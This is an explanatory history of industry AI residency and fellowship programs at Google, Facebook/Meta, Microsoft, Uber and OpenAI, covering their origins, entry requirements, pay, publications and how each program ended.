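# The Google AI Residency and the Spread of Industry AI Residency Programs

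## Google's AI residency: a paid year of research training

An AI residency is a paid, full-time post, usually lasting a year, in which a company trains someone to do AI research or engineering under a mentor. Google announced its version in October 2015 as the Google Brain Residency, named after the company's deep learning team. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. By 2018, Facebook, Microsoft and Uber had their own year-long residencies. From 2024, AI companies also opened fellowships, usually shorter, in AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm or acting against the intentions of their developers and users. Google's program seems the most likely model for the others.

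### Why a company would train its own researchers

Google Research's program page, *Google AI Residency Program*, likened the residency to a year of a Master's or PhD in deep learning. Residents would read papers, work on research projects and try to publish, but they would not receive a degree. Colin Raffel, who joined the first cohort straight from a PhD, found his daily routine almost unchanged. In *My Year at Brain*, he described reading papers for an hour or two each morning, writing code for experiments the rest of the day, and reporting to several people who acted as advisers.

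Interns at Google were normally still students, but residents had to finish any studies before they started. Jeff Dean, the leader of Google Brain, reported in *The Google Brain Team* (2017), his review of the team's year, that it hosted 46 interns in 2016, most of them PhD students. Google took on residents to learn research on fixed-term contracts, whereas an ordinary research job is open-ended and goes to someone who can already do the work.

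Google trained people itself because machine learning experts were scarce. In June 2016 the journalist Steven Levy reported in the magazine Backchannel that universities were not yet producing them in large numbers, which made retraining "a necessity" for Google. The blogger pbokelly (2016) reproduced the passage in *How Google is Remaking Itself as a “Machine Learning First” Company*, along with a remark by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that Google made offers to all his students. Levy was writing about engineers who already worked at Google. The company had an internal course for them, the Machine Learning Ninja Program, which took 18 engineers a year for six months with expert mentors. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, Dean estimated that about 10% of the company's 25,000 developers were proficient in machine learning, and he wanted all of them to be.

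The residency extended the same solution to outsiders. Google said it aimed to train "the next generation of deep learning researchers" and cited a need for people with hands-on experience. The year-long contract also gave the company time to evaluate potential hires, though Google did not give that as a reason.

### From 27 residents to nine locations

The first 27 residents arrived in June 2016. By Dean's count, Google had chosen them from more than 2,200 applicants, accepting about one in eighty. Seven months into the program, Dean and Phillips (2017) reported in *Google Brain Residency Program* that the residents' degrees ranged from bachelor's to PhD, in subjects from computer science to biology and neuroscience, and that some residents had spent years in industry.

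A second class followed in July 2017. Metz and Liu (2017), who were members of the first class, reported 35 people in the second in *The Google Brain Residency Program*. Two months later, Dean (2017) reported 36 in *The Google Brain Team’s Approach to Research*. That autumn Google renamed the program the Google AI Residency and opened it to more teams. Applicants for 2018 could choose among Google Brain, the Machine Perception group and Google AI New York. The 2018 class was the first to work in teams across Google's global offices, according to Google Research's *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (2018).

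By November 2019 the program had grown to "nearly 100 residents from nine locations", according to its manager, Katie Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*. She compared that figure with 27 residents in 2016, which suggests it is the size of one year's program and not a running total, but she gave no breakdown. The nine locations match the 2019 intake, for which *all-about-ai-residency*, a volunteer list of such programs by the GitHub user ankitshah009 (2018), records nine sites: four in the United States, two in Canada, and Accra, Zürich and Tel Aviv. Meckley also announced that residents in the next cycle could extend their stay from 12 months to up to 18.

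As the program grew, its stated entry requirements became stricter. In its flyer for the 2018 round, Google (2017) invited people who "may have limited research experience but a strong desire to do more." For 2019, according to the volunteer list, Google preferred applicants with research experience in machine learning. Opportunity Desk's *Google AI Residency Program 2020 for Leaders in STEM Fields* (2019), a notice on an opportunities site, listed such experience among the eligibility conditions for 2020. Open-source projects or time in a campus lab would count, so the bar was not high. Still, a physicist or biologist with no machine learning experience was a better fit for the program in 2017 than in 2020.

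### A resident's year

Joe Antognini, an astronomer who had studied the motion of systems of a few bodies, joined the 2017 cohort and later wrote about the experience on his website. Dean (2017) set out the timetable for that cohort in *Submit your application by Friday, January 13th 2017*, a message to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list. Applications opened on September 1, 2016 and closed on January 13, 2017. Interviews were to begin in February, with answers by April and a start in early July, ten months after applications opened. Dean asked for a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or equivalent practical experience, plus programming skill and some prerequisite courses. Julius Adebayo, another 2017 resident, recalled in a profile on Google's student blog (Google, 2017) that his interview had a coding part and a research part.

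According to Antognini, orientation took three weeks. Google's published plan for the following round was the same length, with two weeks of company orientation and introductory deep learning classes, followed by a small project to finish within a week. Residents in Antognini's year could then choose from more than a hundred project pitches. Google also let residents propose their own ideas. Residents' mentors depended on which projects they chose. A resident could have several mentors at once, and the mentors changed as projects started and ended.

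Residents had more computing power for their experiments than most doctoral students did. During his PhD, Raffel had spent a lot of time getting more performance out of a single GPU, the type of chip on which researchers train neural networks. At Google Brain he could easily start experiments on dozens or even hundreds of them. This let him try many more ideas and settings and be a bit careless about efficiency.

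Time was the scarcer resource. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and each big conference has one submission deadline a year. For a resident who started in July 2017, the deadlines were late October for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), early February for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and mid-May for the conference then known as NIPS. After orientation and the weeks spent picking a project, a resident had less than three months for research before the first deadline. Decisions on papers submitted for the last one came in September, after the cohort had left. First projects often fail, and for residents whose first project did, February was the realistic target.

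Antognini also avoided the annual deadlines by publishing in a journal. His Google Research profile, *Joseph Antognini*, lists "Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training", a 2018 paper written with several colleagues. It measures how far increasing the batch size, the number of examples a network processes between adjustments, reduces the number of training steps. This requires training networks repeatedly at different settings, which a newcomer would probably struggle to finish between August and October. The profile also mentions work on turning spectrograms (charts of a sound's frequencies over time) back into audio, and on problems in astronomy. A resident with such broad interests had to decide early which of them could yield a paper in time.

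Raffel, who already had a PhD, is an example of how experience helped residents. His first idea was a model that would shorten a sequence, such as a recording of speech, by deciding which elements to keep. It did badly on a standard speech recognition test, with an error rate of about 30%, compared with about 17% for the best systems. He wrote it up anyway as a short workshop paper for ICLR, then reused the mechanism to let a translation or speech model produce output while the input was still arriving. That version became a full ICML paper. He was able to work quickly partly because Google teams already had code for similar models, so he could add his method to four existing codebases.

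Most American doctoral programs take applications in December, about five months after a residency starting in July would begin, so a resident who wanted to go straight on to a PhD would usually have had to apply with papers still under review and few or none accepted.

### What the residents published

Seven months into the first year, Dean and Leslie Phillips, the program's manager, reported that residents had submitted 21 papers. At the one-year mark, Metz and Liu counted over 30 published and another 18 under review. By September 2017, Dean reported more than 40 accepted papers. These numbers also reflect the deadlines, since 14 of the early submissions went to ICLR and some acceptances came only after the residents' year had ended.

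Some of the papers were substantial:

- In "Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning", the resident Barret Zoph and the Google researcher Quoc Le had one neural network design parts of another. A component it came up with for processing sequences outperformed the widely used LSTM design on a variety of tasks.
- "Deep Information Propagation", by the residents Samuel Schoenholz and Justin Gilmer with two senior colleagues, predicted from theory which networks would train at all, as a possible substitute for large trial-and-error searches.
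- "Outrageously Large Neural Networks" described a network made of many specialist subnetworks, of which only a few work on any given input. The resident Azalia Mirhoseini was the second author, after Noam Shazeer, and Le and Dean were among the others.

The early list includes at least four projects twice, once as a paper accepted at a workshop or regional meeting and again as a submission to ICLR, so there were fewer distinct projects than papers.

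It is harder to work out what the residency itself contributed. Google Brain submitted 34 papers to ICLR that year, and residents were authors on a number equal to about two fifths of that, a lot for 27 people in their first months. But Google had picked those 27 from over 2,200 applicants, at least one of them had just finished a doctorate in the field, and they were writing with some of the best-known researchers in deep learning. Zoph's paper with one colleague and Mirhoseini's with a larger team each count once, and we can't tell from either what the resident would have written elsewhere. A fair test would follow applicants who narrowly missed a place, but Google published no such study. The closest available comparison is with the team's interns. According to Dean, there were more than 50 a year, and they co-authored roughly a quarter of the team's publications in 2017, usually as the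 main authors. Interns stayed for less time, so a good part of the residents' output may have been due to the mentors and the compute, and less to the full year.

### Pay, permanent jobs and where residents went

Residents joined Google as full-time employees for a fixed term, with full access to the company's internal tools. Antognini complained that Google paid them a base salary but no stock, which can be a big share of a researcher's income at a large technology company. He also found the rules for conversion to a permanent job at Google unclear. The FAQ on Google's program page partly supports him, since it covered visas, mentors and locations but not pay or conversion. Residents needed this information because they had to decide halfway through the year whether to apply elsewhere.

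Google's separate Engineering Residency was a year-long program for entry-level software engineers that began in 2014. It drew similar complaints on a larger scale, according to the Reuters report *Google drops engineering residency after protests over 'inequities'* (Dastin and Dave, 2021). Its residents also received no stock. One source said more than 500 current and former residents had signed a protest letter, and a year after the letter, in June 2021, Google confirmed that it was replacing the program.

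Metz and Liu wrote that "many" of the first cohort were staying on the Google Brain team as full-time employees, while others were leaving for PhD programs at universities including Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and Toronto. In 2019 Meckley also wrote that "many" residents stayed, and added non-profits and other companies to the list of places the others went. Neither post gave a number, so the share who stayed is unknown. Those who stayed took different kinds of jobs. Raffel became a research scientist, Luke Metz a research associate and Yun Liu a software engineer. Raffel had planned to take a university postdoc but changed his mind because he knew of no other lab where researchers had as much freedom. He added, "Fortunately Google is on board with this decision", which suggests that a full-time job was not automatic.

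For some residents, the year served more as a change of direction. Melody Guan had a background in statistics, physics and chemistry, no experience with deep learning and no serious programming experience. She had planned to do a PhD in statistics but went on to the computer science program at Stanford. The residency was looking for people like Guan, and her case is better evidence of its effect than the paper counts are, though it is only one case and Google chose to publicize it.

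### An end without an announcement

The last application round on record, for a fifth cohort starting in 2020, closed on December 19, 2019. An older copy of Meckley's post, Google Research's *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (2019), ended with a call for applicants to that cohort, which the current copy omits. The volunteer list on GitHub, which its owner updated until January 2023, includes rounds at OpenAI, Apple and other companies for 2021 to 2023 but none for Google's AI residency.

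The last sign that the program was running is a Reuters story from June 2021, in which Dastin and Dave wrote that Google still had an 18-month program for AI researchers and had no updates on it. This is equally consistent with a program that was still recruiting and one that was finishing its final cohort, because a resident who started in the second half of 2020 and took the full extension would have left around the turn of 2022. Google does not seem to have announced the end or explained it publicly. The pandemic, the cost and the quarrel over the engineering program are all possible reasons, but there is no evidence for any of them. Google Brain merged into Google DeepMind in April 2023, too late to explain the missing rounds.

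Google still takes beginners into its AI teams, but mostly while they are students. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* offers paid internships of 12 to 24 weeks and requires enrolment in a bachelor's, master's or PhD program, which excludes the career-changers the residency was meant for. Google's Pre-Doctoral Researcher post in India is closer to the residency. It lasts 24 months and is meant for people considering a doctorate, according to the job notice on PowerToFly. Apna's *Pre-Doctoral Researcher in Machine Learning and AI* advertised it as a fixed-term contract for 2026 starts. In the job notice, Google asks for research experience in almost the same words as in the residency's 2020 notice, including the examples of open-source projects and campus labs. Google has not presented either program as the residency's successor.

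## The residencies at Facebook, Microsoft and Uber

Facebook, Microsoft and Uber opened applications for year-long residencies between December 2017 and March 2018, while Google's second cohort was partway through its year. The new programs were to start in the summer or autumn of 2018. None of the three companies published the size of a cohort, so we can't compare their programs' scale with Google's. Facebook mainly wanted research papers from its residents, Microsoft wanted to train engineers, and Uber hoped for both research and help with its own business.

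### Facebook: a year before the PhD

Facebook placed its first residents in FAIR, its AI research group, in Menlo Park and New York. Opportunity Desk's *Facebook AI Research Residency Program 2018* (2017) reproduces the first call for applicants. Under its terms, each resident would have a senior researcher or engineer as a mentor. The two would pick a problem that interested them both, devise a new deep learning method for it, and submit a paper to a leading conference. Facebook asked for a bachelor's degree in a technical subject or equivalent practical experience, along with programming skill and courses in linear algebra, probability and calculus. Applicants also had to know a deep learning platform such as PyTorch, which researchers use to build and train neural networks.

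Facebook later relaxed these conditions. For the 2020 round, it required only coding experience and permission to work in the country, according to the *2020 AI Residency Guide*, a survey by the AI news site Synced. The degree, the mathematics courses and the deep learning platform had become preferences. Google, meanwhile, was asking for more research experience with each round.

Facebook admitted people at very different stages of their careers. Meta's *Q&A with Facebook AI residents Tatiana Likhomanenko and Siddharth Karamcheti* (2019) features two members of the first cohort. Likhomanenko already had a PhD from a computer science department and four years' experience applying machine learning to particle physics. She worked on speech recognition systems that could handle words outside a fixed vocabulary. Karamcheti came from a bachelor's degree in computer science and creative writing.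 He studied how instructions in ordinary language could help a robot break chores into simple actions, like opening a cupboard, and recombine those actions for new chores. He then left for a PhD at Stanford.

Eric Mintun, a string theorist who joined in 2019, reported having "zero formal training in AI" before applying, but had spent about a year learning the basics and working on a side project with a computer science professor (Facebook, 2019). Successful applicants had probably prepared more than Facebook's short list of requirements suggests.

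Facebook's residents for 2020–21 earned a salary and most benefits, but no stock, annual bonus or merit raise, according to *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Residency Program @ Facebook AI* (2019), a notice on a website of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). By then Facebook was also taking residents in Seattle and London, and it paired each resident with a researcher and an engineer. The program lasted 12 months, with no extensions. At the end, "exceptional performers" could interview for a permanent job.

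Few residents seem to have used the program that way, at least by the 2021–22 cohort, when the company had become Meta. Meta (2022) profiled 14 residents, whom it called "some of the members" of the cohort. Six worked in Menlo Park, three each in New York and London, and two in Seattle. Their projects ranged from robots that load a dishwasher to suit different people's preferences to models that predict the properties of molecules. Five were going on to PhDs at universities including Stanford and Edinburgh, four more planned to apply, two were returning to finish master's degrees, and one was joining a biotech company. Meta gave no plans for the other two and did not report that any of the 14 was staying. Because Meta chose whom to profile, these proportions may not hold for the whole cohort.

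For the 2023 cohort, Meta's *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Residency Program* stated that the residency would not convert to a permanent job. Residents could still interview for one, and Meta no longer invited only exceptional performers, so their prospects may not have changed much. The larger change was that residents whose projects were going well could now stay for up to 12 more months, which could double the length of the program.

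Meta also narrowed the intake. In a job advertisement that the University of Southern California's engineering school reposted for its students (USC Viterbi, 2023), Meta asked for a foundational knowledge of machine learning and told people with PhDs to consider other roles, so Likhomanenko would have had to apply for a different job. The residency had become a step between a first or second degree and a doctorate, and residents had to run their own projects as doctoral students do. In Moritz's article *Meta AI Residency Program Mentors*, Adina Williams, a mentor in New York, told future residents to expect to be the "main driver" of the work.

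Meta does not seem to have run a later cohort. Its program page still lists autumn 2023 as the latest start date, with applications closed. *Awesome AI Residency Programs* (dangkhoasdc, 2018), another volunteer list on GitHub, has no entry for Meta after 2023, although its owner updated it until April 2025 and added other companies' programs for 2024 and 2025. Meta does not appear to have announced the program's end. A resident who started in autumn 2023 and took the full extension could have stayed until autumn 2025.

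Meta still trains researchers, but now takes them after they have started a PhD. Its AI Mentorship Program began in 2022 at the University of Washington, whose computer science school expected up to five students in the first cohort (Allen School, 2022). According to Meta's job notice for 2026–27, *Visiting Researcher, AI Mentorship Program (PhD)*, doctoral students at four American universities can apply. They work at Meta part-time during the academic year and full-time in summer, for one year or possibly two. Someone like Mintun, who came from another field and was not enrolled anywhere, could not apply.

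### Microsoft: training research software engineers

Microsoft announced its AI Residency in early 2018, with places at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and in Cambridge, England, starting that September. Graduates at any level from bachelor's to PhD could apply if they had substantial coursework in a subject such as computer science, physics or economics and could program in at least one language. Experience with machine learning was desirable, but Microsoft listed "enthusiasm to move into the field" as essential. It promised that residents would work with both researchers and product teams, and encouraged them to apply for a regular job afterwards.

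In Microsoft's *AI Residency*, an account from early 2020, the program manager said the program's purpose was to train research software engineers, who build the software that research projects need and help turn their results into products. The manager had worked in environmental and economic consulting and in financial technology, then joined the first Cambridge cohort after a career break and online courses in machine learning. Most of the other residents were new or recent graduates, usually with at least a master's degree.

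In Cambridge, residents spent the year on two six-month projects. Microsoft assigned the projects according to residents' interests, and residents typically worked in pairs. Researchers and engineers from the Cambridge lab supervised each pair and met with them at least once a week. Residents also attended advanced lectures on the mathematics, theory and practice of machine learning, and ran their own discussions and reading groups. Microsoft kept teaching through the year, whereas Google had held its introductory classes in the first weeks.

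The manager's first project was in medical imaging, which meant learning machine learning techniques and the medical context together. The manager was impressed by how much the team achieved in six months. The second project used language processing to improve search for Xbox, Microsoft's games business. The residents joined a team of product managers, engineers, data scientists, content writers and researchers, with supervisors in Redmond, Montreal and Cambridge. They sat in on the team's meetings to learn what the business needed. The prototype they helped build went into user testing at the end of 2019.

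Microsoft counted a prototype without a paper as a success, though it would have been an unusual way for a Google resident to finish the year. Patents, open-source code, cost savings and feasibility studies also counted. Some residents did publish, and one project on testing software with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, led to a publication at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Another group contributed to Project Cortex, a product for extracting information from a company's documents. The fixed timetable gave every resident a second project after six months, however the first had gone, but six months is short for original research.

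Some residents moved straight into permanent jobs at Microsoft, several of them on teams they had worked with during the year. Others went on to postgraduate study, and the manager expected many of them to come back as research interns. Microsoft published no figures for either group.

The last round on record was for September 2020 to August 2021. The 2023 section of dangkhoasdc's list instead has individual openings in Microsoft's Cambridge Residency, including one for a researcher on large language models and one in game intelligence. Microsoft still recruits for the two-year program, which is open to scientists, engineers, designers and program managers. Residents join a research team and contribute to its project.

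The two programs share a site, part of their names, and some research areas, such as health, but Microsoft does not seem to have presented the Cambridge Residency as a continuation of the AI Residency. Microsoft hires Cambridge residents to do a particular job on a team. They get mentoring, but Microsoft does not advertise a shared lecture course or a change of project halfway through. The program is closer to a fixed-term research post than to a conversion course for people new to AI.

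### Uber: research and the company's own problems

*Introducing the Uber AI Residency* (Ghahramani, Urtasun and Spaeth, 2018) announced Uber's program on February 20, 2018. Residents would work at Uber's San Francisco headquarters in AI Labs, the research group the company had set up in 2016. On March 1, Uber added the Toronto office of its self-driving car unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), as a co-sponsor. People from any academic background could apply.

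Uber's 12-month residency would begin with a learning period, when residents would meet researchers and product teams before choosing a project. Uber would then pair them with mentors. A resident might develop a new learning algorithm, train a model to move people or goods more efficiently, or use anonymized data to study the wage gap. Uber encouraged all residents to publish at the main machine learning conferences.

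That November, Karaletsos, Yumer and colleagues (2018) published *Announcing the 2019 Uber AI Residency*. They invited recent graduates, professionals who wanted stronger AI skills, and people with a quantitative background who hoped to become AI researchers at Uber, but they did not promise a job. They reported that the first cohort had submitted several results to leading venues and that its work was directly useful to the business. A year later, Uber described the second cohort in almost the same sentences, with the year changed, so these statements are weak evidence of what either cohort achieved.

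By then the program was already shrinking. *Announcing the 2020 Uber AI Residency* (Urtasun, Ghahramani and Yumer, 2019) limited the next cohort to self-driving cars. It also dropped the line encouraging residents to publish at the main conferences, and stated only that residents were "often able to share" their work through presentations, blog posts or open-source code. Uber was still looking widely for applicants, and advertised the program to Australians in December (Uber, 2019). It planned to send decisions in mid-March 2020.

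The pandemic then cut Uber's rides business by 80% in April. The company laid off 3,700 people in early May, then another 3,000 on May 18, when it also closed AI Labs, according to *Uber’s new plan* (Abril, 2020). The chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wanted the company to concentrate on its core business, and a research group was easy to cut. Members of the 2019 cohort at AI Labs would have been near the end of their year.

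ATG survived that round of cuts but had lost $499 million in 2019, excluding some expenses. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell it to Aurora, a rival self-driving company (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). Aurora offered jobs to about 75% of ATG's staff, but not to the research team in Toronto, one of the two sites where Uber had planned to put its 2020 residents. Uber gave the Toronto staff 60 days to apply for other jobs at the company (McIntyre, 2020, *Uber’s Toronto staff won’t join Aurora as part of self-driving unit’s acquisition*).

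The sale left the residency without either of its hosts, and Uber does not seem to have run it again. It is unclear whether the 2020 cohort started. By contrast, the research groups behind Google's and Meta's programs continued as those programs faded out.

### What the companies wrote about earlier programs

Uber came closest to acknowledging that it had followed another program's example. Ghahramani and colleagues wrote that it had created the residency "taking inspiration from similar programs", but they did not name any. Uber had few to draw on in February 2018. Facebook had just finished taking its first applications, Microsoft's first residents were still months away, and Google had been running its residency for 20 months. Uber may have looked at several programs, but it almost certainly knew about Google's, the only one of the three with results to learn from.

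Microsoft called its residency "the first Program of its kind" to offer places outside the United States. The phrase implies that similar programs already existed inside the country, as Google's and Facebook's did. Other companies soon offered places abroad too. Uber added Toronto in March 2018 for a summer start, and Google's 2018 cohort worked in offices around the world.

Facebook's first call for applications mentioned no earlier program. It had similar degree and mathematics requirements to Google's and the same emphasis on conference papers, but much of that is standard in advertisements for technical jobs. Mintun's application is better evidence of a link between the programs. An older colleague in Mintun's university physics group had gone to Google's residency. Both belonged to an AI reading group, and other members with ties to Facebook encouraged Mintun to apply there. At least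 some applicants therefore knew both programs and could compare them, which gave Facebook a reason to keep its terms competitive.

Like Google, the companies also wanted to make up for a shortage of experts. *Designing a Hybrid AI Residency* (Da Silva, Stanzani and colleagues, 2021) adds another motive, the need for practical skills that people mostly learn on real projects. Firms with the same problem could have created similar programs independently, but they probably wouldn't have chosen the same name and length within a few months of each other. Still, no founder or manager at Facebook, Microsoft or Uber seems to have publicly named Google as the model, so the only evidence of imitation is the timing, the resemblance and Uber's one vague phrase.

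### The wider spread

Other companies used the name more loosely. Synced's *2019 AI Residency Guide*, from late 2018, included a 12-month residency at the chipmaker NVIDIA for people with PhDs and a strong publication record, which made it more like a postdoc than a way into the field. It also listed a year-long program at Intel and a four-month one at the Japanese company Preferred Networks. IBM and the oil company Shell appear in dangkhoasdc's list for 2019, and the drug company Novartis for 2021. Apple's program, which joined the list in 2021, outlasted most of the early ones. It offers a one-year residency to graduates with advanced degrees, and advertised a post running from July 2025 to July 2026. In Vietnam, VinAI ran a two-year residency and promoted it as a route to PhD programs abroad. These programs all depended on experts to act as mentors, and Da Silva and colleagues argued that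 one-to-one mentoring was very hard to scale and out of reach for smaller firms. In their own program in Brazil, several companies shared the cost of training one cohort. Its 20 residents received a stipend, spent about 30% of their time in classes, and worked in groups on a new set of company problems every three months.

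## OpenAI's Scholars, Fellows and residents

In 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit research institute in San Francisco, ran two training programs that were shorter than the year-long residencies at other companies. Scholars paid people from underrepresented groups in science and engineering to study for three months, which they could do from home. Fellows was a six-month apprenticeship inside an OpenAI research team for people with no formal training in AI. In 2022 OpenAI replaced both with the OpenAI Residency, which pays much more and is mainly a way to recruit employees.

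### Why OpenAI ran two programs

When OpenAI (2018) announced Scholars in March, it acknowledged that its Fellows program and various residencies already helped people develop their skills. But those programs required a longer commitment and some machine learning experience, and many people with families could not "simply pack up and come to the Bay Area." Scholars could work from anywhere in a US time zone if they had the right to work in the US. They needed to be comfortable programming in Python and to understand two articles on calculus and linear algebra.

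The programs also had different goals. OpenAI wanted the Scholars program to make the whole field more diverse, though it also hoped that some scholars would join the company. For the Fellows program, it gave priority to people who could take a full-time job at OpenAI afterwards, according to *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018).

Larissa Schiavo, who led Scholars, also thought that machine learning relied too much on people with traditional academic careers. In Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI* (2018), Schiavo suggested that people of color were more likely to become engineers than to spend five years on a PhD. A program for people who could already write software might therefore reach them sooner.

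Nadja Rhodes, one of those engineers, had worked at Microsoft for almost five years and had taught herself some deep learning. In *OpenAI Scholar*, Rhodes (2018) described "a series of disappointing rejections" from unnamed year-long AI residencies. She concluded that she had too little machine learning experience for them, and she saw Scholars as a way to get more. OpenAI accepted her in late April, and she took leave from her job for the summer.

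### Did the residencies favor credentials?

Some rejected applicants complained online that companies advertised the residencies as open to newcomers but preferred people from elite institutions or with major achievements. They were partly right. Google encouraged people with "non-traditional backgrounds" to apply, and the manager of Facebook's residency told applicants that they didn't need a degree in machine learning "or even in computer science." Both companies admitted people from other fields, but many were already accomplished in those fields. Eric Mintun, the string theorist at Facebook, had a PhD and three years of experience as a postdoc. Some of Microsoft's AI residents also had PhDs.

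There were exceptions, such as Melody Guan at Google, who had no serious programming experience. None of the companies published a comparison of the applicants they accepted with those they rejected, so we can't tell whether they valued credentials in themselves or the skills that tend to come with them. Google's first cohort had about eighty applicants for each place, so even a mild preference for credentials could have had a large effect.

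Rhodes's case doesn't fit the complaint well. Her *cv* lists a computer science degree from Stanford and her years at Microsoft, but the residencies still turned her down. By her own account, she lacked experience in machine learning, and her Stanford degree apparently didn't make up for that.

OpenAI told people worried about credentials that "it's a common myth that you need a PhD to work in AI", and that many of its own employees didn't have one. It chose its first class of eight scholars from over 700 applicants, reviewing every application against the same criteria. Some of the eight still had impressive résumés. Christine Payne had been co-valedictorian at Princeton and had studied neuroscience and medicine at Stanford. Munashe Shumba had a degree from Brown and had worked at Goldman Sachs and Google.

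Others had less common backgrounds. Holly Grimm was a Navajo software developer and painter, and Sophia Arakelyan had been a ballerina and then a business journalist before working with AI startups. Six of the eight were women, and none was a white man. OpenAI had reached people the field often missed, but someone with an ordinary record would still have found it hard to get in.

### Scholars: from three months to six

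In 2018, each scholar received a stipend of $7,500 a month and $25,000 in credits for Amazon's cloud computing service. A mentor met with each of them by video call for at least an hour a week. In return, scholars studied full-time, wrote a weekly blog post about what they were learning, and finished an open-source project. OpenAI hoped the blogs would encourage other people to learn deep learning, and it planned to publish a case study to help other companies start similar programs.

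Rhodes recalled in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* (2018) that scholars wrote their own syllabuses and that nearly all of them were too ambitious. Hers focused on language. For her project, she collected about 20,000 music reviews and trained a model on them to write comments about songs, which a bot posted on Twitter. She had not set aside any data for testing the model, and by the time she needed some, it was too late to collect more. Rhodes thought the summer was worthwhile but warned future applicants that the program was "quite unstructured." She also wanted OpenAI to do more to prepare scholars for the job market.

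OpenAI went on to change both things, though it did not link the changes to her advice. For the 2019 class, OpenAI (2018) guaranteed every scholar an interview for a full-time job. For the class that began in October 2020, OpenAI (2020) introduced a set curriculum, help with finding work, and money to attend a conference. The program had also become longer and better paid:

| Class | Length | Monthly stipend | Total per person | Places offered | Scholars who finished |
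|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | 3 months | $7,500 | $22,500 | 6–10 | 8 |
| Early 2019 | 3 months | $7,500 | $22,500 | 6–10 | 8 |
| Early 2020 | 4 months | $8,500 | $34,000 | 8 | 7 |
| October 2020 | 6 months | $10,000 | $60,000 | 10 | 9 |

OpenAI also expected more of applicants. The terms for early 2020 added two years of software engineering experience (OpenAI, 2019). By that October, OpenAI was also looking for a strong background in mathematics, experience running an independent project, and completion of an online deep learning course before the program started. These were encouraged rather than strictly required, but Scholars had moved closer to the residencies whose entry requirements it was meant to avoid.

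OpenAI picked eight people from 550 applicants for the 2019 class, an acceptance rate of about 1.5% (OpenAI, 2019). Their expertise included literature, cell biology and quantum physics. One of them, Edgar Barraza, worked on knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. In the next class, Alethea Power studied how OpenAI's language model GPT-2 represents grammar, and Kata Slama tried to predict epileptic seizures from brain recordings. OpenAI published both projects. The final class's topics, according to OpenAI (2021), included scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, and the use of human feedback to train models to summarize text. OpenAI's own researchers were working on the same questions.

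OpenAI reported when the first class finished that all eight members were going on to work or teach in machine learning. By 2020 it wrote only that "many" people from the first three classes had done so. Rhodes joined the customer service software company ASAPP as a machine learning engineer in January 2019 and stayed until 2024. Payne stayed at OpenAI as a fellow. Christina Kim, who was in the final class, joined OpenAI's staff and worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4.

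### Fellows: an apprenticeship in a research team

Fellows spent their first two months following a curriculum of key topics in AI, learning about OpenAI's projects and writing a research proposal. They carried out the proposal over the next four months with a mentor from one of the research teams. OpenAI had up to six places in the September 2018 cohort and paid fellows about as much as selective software internships in the Bay Area did. Applicants didn't need a formal background in AI, but they had to show their interest through past projects or significant self-study. For the February 2019 cohort, OpenAI also wanted applicants to have experience with a research project.

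The first six fellows finished in late 2018. Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, wrote that each had gone "from a machine learning beginner to core OpenAI contributor" in six months, and that all six had written or contributed to papers. "Beginner" probably understated their experience, given the entry requirements. OpenAI also used the word for the next cohort, which included Payne, who had spent a year on online courses and then three months as a scholar.

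Yilun Du worked on energy-based models, which learn to give realistic data a low score, called its energy, and unrealistic data a high one. Du found ways to make them easier to train at larger scale, and the resulting models produced better images than other leading models of a similar kind. Sam McCandlish, another of OpenAI's first fellows, found a predictable tradeoff between how much experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance and how long it takes to train. At Google, Joe Antognini and colleagues studied a closely related question about batch size the same year.

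McCandlish co-wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a 2020 paper on predicting how a language model's performance improves with its size, data and compute. In 2021 McCandlish left OpenAI and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karl Cobbe, also from the first cohort, stayed at OpenAI. By 2020 Cobbe was mentoring a scholar whose project used CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe and colleagues had built to test whether AI systems could handle levels they had not seen in training. In 2021 Cobbe was the lead author of a paper on solving math word problems with language models. Two other former fellows, Payne and Johannes Otterbach, also mentored scholars in 2020.

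OpenAI hired "a number" of the first cohort. In May 2019, it announced that it had hired all six members of the second, whose backgrounds included classical music, statistics and mathematics (OpenAI, 2019). Over about three years, Scholars and Fellows together led to more than 20 full-time hires, or one in six of the company's technical staff, although OpenAI had not set up Scholars mainly to recruit.

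OpenAI also published part of the fellows' introductory curriculum as a free course on deep reinforcement learning, "Spinning Up in Deep RL", which contains short code examples, exercises and tutorials. Hart Andrin, who became an OpenAI resident several years later, cited it as an example of what people could practice on before applying.

### The OpenAI Residency

The last class of scholars finished in April 2021. The end date of Fellows is less clear. The last cohort OpenAI seems to have advertised was due to start in July 2019, but Jackie Hehir, who managed the later Residency, recalled that OpenAI merged the two programs in 2022. OpenAI may have kept taking fellows without a public call. When it announced the Residency, OpenAI called both programs "former" and set the first cohort for April 2022.

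The Residency kept the six-month length of the older programs but dropped the curriculum. Residents joined a team and worked on its current projects. In *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024), a recorded OpenAI discussion, Kim said one reason for the change was that Scholars had mostly done their own projects, which left them somewhat isolated. Residents were also employees with a full salary, and OpenAI helped them with visas and moving to San Francisco. OpenAI promised a "special effort" to hear from underrepresented groups but no longer required applicants to belong to one. The program's stated aim was now to provide a path to a job at OpenAI.

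In an information session recorded in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), Hehir said the salary was $210,000 a year, or $105,000 for six months, compared with $60,000 for the last scholars. OpenAI was hiring a little over 30 residents that year and had replaced fixed cohorts with rolling start dates. Residents worked closely with a mentor for the first 60 to 90 days, starting with a small project before taking on a major one. They gave presentations halfway through and at the end.

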